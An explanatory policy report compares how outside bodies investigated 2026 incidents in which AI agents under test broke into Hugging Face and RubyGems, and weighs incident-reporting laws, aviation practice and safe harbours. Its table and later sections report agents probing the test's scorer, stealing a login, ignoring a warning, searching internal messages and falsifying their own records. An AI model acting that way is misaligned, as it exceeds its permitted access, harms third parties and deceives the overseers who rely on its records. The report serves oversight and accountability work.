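| Assessor | Data seen | Time taken | Who could redact | Main finding | Later corrections or additions |
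|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, on OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Four weeks, with six days on site | OpenAI | Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scorer worked | The team corrected its drafts before publishing; Swarm traces later added public evidence |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Company disclosures, METR's report and other research | Published two months after OpenAI accepted responsibility | The panel itself; the UN had no power of approval | Misaligned goals, capability and a permissive environment came together | The first version is marked unedited, and the panel promised to post any updates |
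| Wiedermann-Moeller | Traces of the agents' activity on Hugging Face | About a week from discovery to publication by Reuters | No company | Agents probed Hugging Face from 13 May | OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event |
| Swarm traces | Over 80,000 pieces of code from public web addresses | Two weeks | The authors, who made some cuts at Hugging Face's request | Agents ignored a warning and searched internal messages | The authors call the dataset preliminary |
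| Anthropic, on its own models | Its own internal evidence | Disclosures over six weeks | Anthropic | Models acted recklessly in four break-ins, with no attempt at concealment | A case that UK testers reported is not among the four |
| METR, on Anthropic's risk report | The report and examples withheld from the public | Published about three months after the July date of Anthropic's claim | Some examples stayed out of the public version | The risk was probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited | The withheld examples worsened METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring |
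| AI Incident Database | News stories and official statements | Days to years after the event | Its editors choose what to include | An index of incidents, without its own investigation | Editors can add new reports to an entry |

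## What would let outsiders investigate AI incidents quickly and well?

In the incidents of 2026, outsiders saw only what a company agreed to show them or what its agents had left on public websites. Several governments now require AI companies to report some incidents, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to open its records to METR.

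### The rules in force at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the most capable models. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a report must give the incident's date and nature and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. State officials may pass reports to lawmakers and the federal government, but the public has no right to see them.

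At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's definition explains why. It covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to injury or death
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to injury or death
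- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, with the bar set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Nobody was hurt, so only deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for deception in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought OpenAI's test probably didn't count as one designed to provoke deception, because it measured hacking skill. They also doubted that a breach with little financial damage showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

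Snow spoke 16 days before METR reported that agents had put false entries in their own records. That report is much better evidence of deception than anything public in July. California could still decide that the breach does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a state needs an incident report to make that judgement, so the law should not require the judgement before the report. New York and Illinois use the same definition and so have the same gap.

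State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, also concludes that the state needs fuller reporting of serious incidents and stronger outside assessment.

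The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The doubt is probably partly because the requirement applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

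The severity threshold is also unclear. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). GovAI points out that even when a company does report, EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The EU AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is probably the closest thing in force to an outside investigator with legal backing. But this power concerns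 models covered by the Act, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

The US federal government relies on promises from AI companies. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

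In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the four layers covers reporting or investigating an incident. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the separate federal framework for reviewing models before release had no public standard for reporting incidents either.

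### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants the state and EU rules to go further. The Hugging Face case is a good test of GovAI's recommendations because OpenAI has published a timeline of what its staff noticed.

GovAI proposes requiring companies to report near misses. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the agents' message boards around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, reports would have been due by about 10 June, 12 July and 20 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so only the May report would have been certain to arrive before the attack. Officials might not have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff thought the June alert was no reason to stop testing.

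A broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. A concrete trigger, such as an AI agent reaching the internet without permission, would help staff recognise what to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice first and the details later if reporting quickly would interfere with fixing the problem.

GovAI would also include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would have removed any doubt that the breach counted, since it happened in an internal test. It would also have covered the theft of a Hugging Face user's login on 13 May by an agent in training, if OpenAI had noticed it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley, but a risk assessment doesn't report a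 specific incident. Some earlier proposals also left out incidents before deployment. For example, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) borrowed from aviation and nuclear power but was designed for incidents after a model's deployment.

Requiring independent investigations of serious incidents would have changed the most. An investigator could have examined the week after 13 July and the decisions of OpenAI's staff, both of which METR had agreed to leave out. But a lot depends on who decides what is serious, and under California's present threshold nobody would have investigated.

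A reliable way to tell whose agent did something would have saved at most four days in July, the time between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI tracing the attack to its own agents. It would have helped much more with RubyGems, where OpenAI learned of its agents' role from outsiders. These agents falsified their own records, so any identifying label would have to come from equipment they could not control.

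GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve. If the logs had been time-stamped and stored where agents couldn't reach them, METR would not have had to estimate when actions happened or wonder whether agents had edited the message board. Preserving the model would also help, but only if investigators could run it, which METR's team could not do.

GovAI also proposes pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested protecting developers from liability arising from what they report. A safe harbour would have made little difference to OpenAI's July disclosure, which came a day after the company traced the attack, but it might have encouraged a report in May or June.

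US aviation has long protected people who report their own mistakes. According to TinyFish, a technology company, NASA receives confidential reports of near misses, and the aviation regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations do not qualify. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have earned protection by reporting the message boards, but not for the breach itself. That limit seems right, because a company should not be able to escape its victims' claims by reporting first.

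GovAI's last recommendation is to require plans for fixing failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. An outside check on OpenAI's repairs might have delayed the restart of its tests on 7 July, four days before the attack. Sharing lessons could have prompted other companies to check their own test environments for internet connections, the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents. Some companies had already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear.

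### How aviation investigates accidents

Aviation already has most of what GovAI recommends. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets out how countries investigate aircraft accidents.

| | Aviation under Annex 13 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The country where the accident happened must promptly notify the other countries involved | Both companies disclosed it publicly by choice, and OpenAI notified the EU |
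| Evidence | Investigators control the wreckage and the flight recorders | OpenAI held the transcripts and decided which to share |
| Company experts | They advise, under an independent lead | OpenAI's staff answered questions, commented on drafts and could remove text |
| First report | A preliminary report within 30 days | The outsiders' only public report came 36 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility |
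| Blame | Investigators look for causes and leave blame to others | The agreed questions left out the decisions of OpenAI's staff |

The manufacturer's engineers often understand an aircraft better than anyone else, so investigators need them. Annex 13 lets the manufacturer's country appoint a representative, who can bring company advisers. That country can also comment on the draft final report. Investigators can attach comments they reject to the report, so readers see the disagreement. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove material without readers ever seeing it. Manufacturers also have to accept limits on what they publish. In 2024 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after the company shared details with journalists.

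Evidence can be lost even in aviation. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and because it kept only two hours of audio, it recorded over the sounds of the accident. AI companies could store much longer records cheaply.

The 30-day report is limited to early facts, which makes it easier to get right. Such a report on the Hugging Face breach could have described the systems, the models and the sequence of events known by mid-August, and left motives for later. But early facts help only if someone acts on them. Thirty days after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, Indonesia published a preliminary report showing that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down. Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than four months after the report.

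The comparison with plane crashes fails in several ways. A plane crash is obvious and happens in one place, whereas OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for roughly two months before outsiders reported it. It is also unclear which country should investigate an American company's agents on a German website. Pilots normally have no control over the flight recorder, but AI agents may be able to alter the records of their own actions. A crash is over by the time investigators arrive, but agents may still be running or may have left something behind.

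Aircraft of one type stay in service for decades, so a recommendation about a faulty part remains useful for years. AI companies replace their models within months, so a finding about one model's behaviour may not apply to its successor. Recommendations about logs, test networks and staff decisions would probably last longer. AI investigators could run the same model from the same starting point hundreds of times, changing one condition each time, whereas aviation investigators cannot repeat a crash.

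Aviation's practice of investigating causes separately from blame is also harder to copy in AI. Regulators can fine airlines that break the rules, and courts can award damages to victims. After MH17 was shot down, the Dutch Safety Board investigated the cause while the police investigated who was responsible. US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. AI has few equivalent bodies to assign blame, so a strict no-blame rule could mean that nobody holds an AI company accountable. California's attorney general has, however, announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach.

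Investigators should also examine management, even under the no-blame rule. Aviation accident investigators routinely review an airline's training, maintenance and safety culture, because failures in these areas can cause crashes. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that backed SB 1047, complained that METR's report included little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

### Three designs for outside investigation

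Governments and companies can arrange an outside investigation in three main ways: invite a team after each incident, create a permanent investigator with legal powers, or keep a roster of experts whose access terms companies have signed in advance.

| | Invited ad hoc team | Standing investigator | Pre-agreed roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if the company agrees, and never if it refuses | Hours to start, but disputes over evidence can take months | Hours to days, because the terms already exist |
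| Skill | Can recruit the best people free that week | Must compete with AI companies' pay and stay in practice between incidents | Draws on many specialists, though some may be busy or have changed jobs |
| Capture | The team may want another invitation | Politicians choose its leaders, and staff may come from the industry or hope to join it | Companies may influence who is on the list |
| Trade secrets | The company can insist on a redaction right | Law can compel disclosure and punish leaks | The contract can send disputed cuts to a neutral referee |
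| Liability | Company lawyers may narrow the questions | Staff may say little unless the law limits how lawsuits can use their answers | A contract can protect the experts but cannot bind victims or prosecutors |

The best argument for having companies invite outside teams is that this has already worked without a new law. METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement eight days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, and they published more about the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's own report did. The strongest objection is that the company most in need of investigation is the least likely to invite anyone. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones, which gives every company a reason to disclose less.

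A standing investigator could demand records from any date, interview staff about their decisions, and investigate a company that refused to cooperate. Senator Markey's bill would create a board like this. One weakness of such a board is its exposure to politics, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board's members showed. Recruiting may be as serious a problem. Of the writers and advisers listed in *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. An investigator hiring from such a small pool would often have to examine its staff's former colleagues or future employers. Strict rules on changing jobs would reduce these conflicts of interest but make hiring harder.

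The roster's main advantage is that the parties would settle the terms before either knew what had gone wrong, so a company couldn't choose dates that left out an embarrassing week. The terms could require the company to freeze its logs at once and hand over every transcript that met a simple rule. In the Hugging Face case, the team got a nearly complete set of transcripts on its third visit, in mid-August. With such terms, it might have had one at the end of July.

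The strongest objection to the roster is that companies would still have to sign the contract, and might accept only weak terms that would then apply to every incident. A company could also break the contract if it preferred the consequences to revealing the evidence. A law could fix this by requiring companies to participate before they can sell advanced models, but then the roster would need much of the same legislation as a standing investigator.

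Companies could try part of this without a new law by adding a right to investigate incidents to the auditor contracts due by 31 December. However, an auditor that had approved a company's controls would then be investigating why those controls had failed. The US separated the NTSB from its Department of Transportation in the 1970s because accidents can result from the regulator's own mistakes. AI companies would need an incident team separate from their auditor for the same reason.

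A roster seems the best of the three for the next year or two, because it would fix the delays and the selective dates that weakened the OpenAI investigation. But investigating a company that refuses to sign would require legal powers.

### Protecting researchers who work without an invitation

None of these designs would protect people like those who traced OpenAI's agents on public websites. GovAI's safe harbour covers developers, and SB 53 protects employees who report safety risks. The California Governor's Office (2025) says members of the public can also report potential critical safety incidents to the state, but being able to report does not itself protect them from lawsuits.

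The best-known proposal is by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies' terms of use often forbid the actions this requires, such as coaxing a model into producing dangerous instructions. Researchers who do it may lose their accounts or risk lawsuits under US laws on computer hacking or copyright. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). They wanted people outside the company to help decide who qualified, since a company could otherwise favour friendly researchers.

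*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a centre that passes each report to every developer affected. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. Similar coordination has existed in cybersecurity for decades.

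US law protects outside researchers only in part. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but companies can still sue, and research on a model's bias or deception may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law that bans breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, mostly did not come from that law. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, two representatives and four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, and it covers independent evaluation and reporting.

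A promise from the AI company would not cover everything that outside investigators do. The Swarm traces group found code containing login details that worked until Hugging Face cancelled them in July. Anyone who had tested them before then would have entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and OpenAI could not have waived Hugging Face's right to object.

A safe harbour would be more useful for experiments. Some of the agents in the July test ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders could have given it similar tasks and watched whether it set up message boards. But if researchers succeeded in recreating the incident, their agents might break out of their systems too. The safe harbour should therefore protect only researchers who show that their test is properly cut off from the internet, which OpenAI failed to ensure with far more money and staff.
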